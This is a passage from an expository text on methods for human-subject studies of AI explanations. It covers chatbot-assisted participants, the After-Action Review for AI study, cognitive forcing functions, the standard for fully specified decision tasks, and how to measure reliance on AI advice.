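The Mechanical Turk figure is alarming, but it comes from only 49 people, and about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, possibly because the accounts were coordinated. The earlier experiments with Marvin and with the plates of food also recruited through Mechanical Turk, but they ran before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

Asking for multiple-choice answers does little to prevent assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved answers such as choices, ratings or exact values, which are typical of explanation studies.

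Participants who let a chatbot answer for them can dilute the result just as non-readers do. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which is what the formula gives for *c* = 0.9. At 1%, the loss would be negligible. In another simulation they cite, AI assistance inflated a result, so it can bias results in either direction.

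The measured effect also shrinks if people in the comparison group get explanations elsewhere. If half of the people given an explanation use it, and 10% of the people without one get an equally good explanation from a chatbot, the measured effect is (0.5 − 0.1) × *D*, or 4 points instead of 5 when *D* is 10.

Removing the fastest answers from the privacy survey would have kept most of the suspected AI users and removed people who were simply quick. People flagged for AI use took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372, although this difference was not statistically significant. Asking participants whether they had used AI was no better on Prolific, where nobody admitted it. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants beforehand not to use AI, they flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 who had received no such request. With groups this small, the difference could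 easily be due to chance.

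## Prescribing what participants do: structured review and fully specified decisions

To give every participant the same treatment, researchers can prescribe more of what participants do. They can set a procedure so that everyone examines an explanation in the same way. They can also specify the decision problem so that everyone knows what counts as a good answer.

### The steps of After-Action Review for AI

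The US Army devised After-Action Review to assess soldiers' decisions in training, and civilians have since used it in medicine, transport and emergency response. Mai, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2020) adapted it for AI agents. They were concerned that, without a rigorous process, people might assess the same agent very differently only because they used different methods.

The adapted version, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), has seven steps:

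1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The assessor identifies what happened.
5. The assessor describes why it happened.
6. The assessor records what they have learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor records what they have learned from all of them.

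In earlier work by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the review helped them organise their thoughts. Testing whether it also helps people find faults requires a comparison group.

### The same explanation with and without the review

For *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simplified StarCraft game and looked for faults in its reasoning at two points. The researchers used coin tosses to assign participants, with 33 doing the structured review and 32 in a comparison group.

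Both groups saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered, the situations it predicted would result and its estimated chances of winning. The diagram contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that it would have 21 marines, although its buildings could have produced at most four.

All participants predicted the agent's next move, then watched it. The comparison group described what the agent had done, while the review group also said why it had done so and what they would change. For each problem they found in the diagram, participants in the review group answered the same three questions and could label the problem. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, whereas the comparison group could move around it freely.

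For each fault, participants could earn one point for locating it and one for describing it. With ten faults, the two main scores for each person were

recall = points / 20 and precision = points / (2 × number of reports).

Reporting the same fault again earned no extra points.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
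| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences are statistically significant, although the difference in precision is only just so (p = 0.046). For each of the ten faults, the share of participants who found it was also higher in the review group. The paper describes this group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the group's average recall was about three times as high.

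Most of this gain came from writing more reports. People with the review wrote 2.1 times as many, and each report earned about 1.4 times as many points. They also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the benefit may have come just from the extra time.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the questions, the labels and the rule about rows. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling helped, because participants whose labels named concepts from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.5). But people who understand a fault are also better able to name it. To test whether labelling helped, researchers would have to give the labelling feature to a random half of the review group.

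This result matters for any study that attributes participants' performance to an explanation. If one laboratory tested a diagram with the structured review and another tested an equally clear diagram without it, the first diagram could appear three times as effective. The experiment does not show how much the diagram itself helped, because the faults were in predictions that only the diagram displayed, so a group without it could not have found them.

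### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions can be much simpler than a seven-step review. They interrupt people at the moment of decision to make them think, for example with a checklist or a pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed this advice immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise,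 waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another condition had no AI. Each person tried two designs.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

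Forcing reduced overreliance, the tendency to follow wrong advice, but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. With forcing, they seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

The evidence on whether participants liked the forcing designs less is mixed. They rated these designs as significantly more complex, but average trust (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) and preference (3.62 against 3.78) were not significantly lower. Trust and preference were significantly lower among the half of participants who most enjoy demanding mental work. Participants who trusted and preferred a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

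Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefited this same half. That holds for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. But both halves benefited about equally in choosing the ingredient to remove, where accuracy on the AI's errors rose from 8% to 29% in this half and from 9% to 26% in the other.

Every forcing design came with an explanation, so the study cannot show whether people used the explanation. Someone who answered first could ignore it and keep their answer, and someone who never clicked the button could not follow bad advice. Jessica Hullman's blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) argues that researchers should recognise when an interruption, rather than a new explanation, caused an improvement. She proposes using the effect of forcing as a baseline for more complicated remedies.

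Suppose people catch 10% of an AI's errors when its advice appears immediately, 22% when it appears after a pause, and 27% when it appears after a pause with an explanation. Researchers who compared only the first and last groups would attribute a gain of 17 percentage points to the explanation, although it added five. They can separate the two effects only by including the group that had the pause alone.

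Cognitive forcing does not always work better than a full explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which some participants saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more.

### When does a choice count as an error?

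Khanna and colleagues prescribed the procedure but let participants decide what counted as a fault. They told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", and then scored the reports against their own list of ten faults. A participant who reported an oddity not on the list followed the instructions but scored lower on precision. This affected both groups, so it does not undermine the comparison between them, but it makes the low scores hard to interpret as failures.

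Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, propose a standard for such claims. Researchers can call a choice flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from the information participants received. Participants therefore need to know:

- the possible states of the world, such as whether a flight will be delayed
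- the actions they can choose
- the payoff for each action in each state
- enough about the probabilities to judge how likely each state is, given what they see.

The paper's example is a decision about booking a flight with help from an AI. The payoffs are:

| Choice | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If the probability of a delay is *q*, the expected payoffs are

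book: 0.5(1 − *q*) − *q* = 0.5 − 1.5*q*

don't book: −0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q* = −0.5 + 1.3*q*.

The two choices pay the same on average when *q* = 1/2.8, or about 36%. At a 40% risk of delay, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents, so the best choice is not to book, even though the flight will be on time in 60% of such cases. A researcher who judged choices by what happened would mark the best choice as wrong more often than right. A participant who did not know the payoffs might reasonably book, because the flight will probably be on time.

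The payoffs are not enough without the probabilities. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If a share *b* of all flights are delayed, the probability that this one will be is

*q* = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)).

The probability that a flight will be delayed when the AI warns of a delay is 31% if one flight in ten is delayed and 50% if one in five is. With the payoffs above, a rational person would ignore the warning in the first case and follow it in the second. Participants who know only that the AI is 80% accurate can't tell which case they are in, so a researcher has no basis for calling them too trusting or too sceptical.

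### How many studies met the standard

Hullman and colleagues applied the standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 had tasks with right and wrong answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some conditions. Another four did not report enough detail to tell.

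Only seven of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. According to the published coding, four of those seven also gave enough information in every condition, including the game with Marvin. Neither of the nutrition experiments by Buçinca's teams was among the four. Two researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, but they report no measure of agreement. The sample ends in 2021, so the current share could be different.

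A study that fails the standard can still show that one design works better than another. Random assignment supports the conclusion that forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but not the further claim that each person who followed one made a bad decision given what they knew. People without the AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who couldn't tell when it was wrong would do better by always following it.

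Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the best possible performance to separate two problems, following the AI too often or too seldom and following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 questions with two possible answers. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on 20 of them and a 40% chance on the other 20. The best policy is to follow it only on the first 20, which gives

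20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 = 30 correct answers.

A person who follows the AI on a random half of the questions relies on it just as often, but gets only 20 right. Always following it would give 26 right answers. This person needs help telling the two kinds of question apart, not more or less trust in the AI. An explanation might provide that help.

To calculate this, researchers need each person's answer from before they saw the advice. But asking for it is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so the measurement may change how people use the advice. Researchers could instead collect first answers from a separate group, though they would then know only how often people in general disagree with the AI on each question, not when a particular person does.

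Even when a task is fully specified, participants can skip or misunderstand the instructions. Hullman and colleagues point out that any test for bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

### What control costs in realism

One objection to prescribing what participants do is that real users follow no script. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) observed practitioners looking for faults in computer vision models. Two-thirds succeeded, using several types of explanation in no standard order. A fixed order can rule out a method that works. For instance, a rule like the one about rows would have prevented P06 from running games in parallel in the ranking study.

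Khanna and colleagues accepted this drawback. They removed large parts of the agent's diagram so that everyone started with the same material, because people who explore a huge explanation freely all see different things. All ten faults had occurred naturally, but they exaggerated nine of them after people in pilot tests rarely found some of the subtler ones. These changes made the comparison clear, but the recall of 23% probably overstates what people would achieve with the full diagram and the original faults.

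How much a script reduces a study's realism depends on whether users will follow the same procedure after the study. An airline or hospital could require its staff to complete a review, in which case a study that omitted the review would be less realistic than one that included it. The makers of a consumer app have less control over how people use it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an expert who says that people typically abandon AI systems that demand mental effort, but that professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate it. Researchers should therefore test the procedure that the eventual users are likely to follow.

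A similar objection applies to stated payoffs, because people outside the laboratory have their own goals. A small bonus cannot make a participant care about a delay as much as someone with an important meeting does. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants do not bring those goals into an experiment. If researchers leave the goal vague, participants guess at it, and the resulting variation is not evidence about real decisions.

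This reply is convincing for online workers judging invented flights, but weaker for experts doing something close to their jobs. A radiologist already has a view of how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to order an unnecessary scan, and may find it hard to act on different payoffs. To get around this in some studies, the paper suggests that researchers first find out what people in a field value, then give those values to new participants as the payoffs.

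### Designs between a script and complete freedom

Researchers can randomise who has access to an explanation, log what participants open and otherwise let them do as they choose. This measures the effect of offering the explanation under fairly natural conditions, diluted by people who never read it. That is the right effect to measure for a company deciding whether to add an explanation to a product, but it is weak evidence of how good the explanation is for someone who studies it.

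A second option is to fix the cases but not the procedure, as Khanna and colleagues did for their comparison group. Participants in that group all examined the same two decisions and the same diagram, in any order they liked. Their scores are comparable because everyone has the same faults to find, and a click log can show how people search. This design can't test whether people would find the relevant part of a large explanation by themselves.

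Researchers can also run an unrestricted study before a controlled one. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, by Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, describes how the Oregon State team did this. Seventeen people first worked one at a time, thinking aloud and marking up the diagram however they pleased. The researchers used what they learned to design the experiment with 65 people. Participants in the first study also answered the review questions, so their work was not completely unrestricted, but the team could still see a variety of approaches before restricting them. Running both studies required a second round of recruitment and weeks of extra piloting.

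None of these designs measures how much the procedure changes the benefit of an explanation. To measure that, researchers would have to test two explanations, each with and without the procedure, and compare the difference between the explanations in the two settings. This comparison combines four group averages instead of two, so its standard error is twice as large for the same total number of people. Matching the precision of Khanna and colleagues' estimate of their review's effect would take about 4 × 65 = 260 participants.
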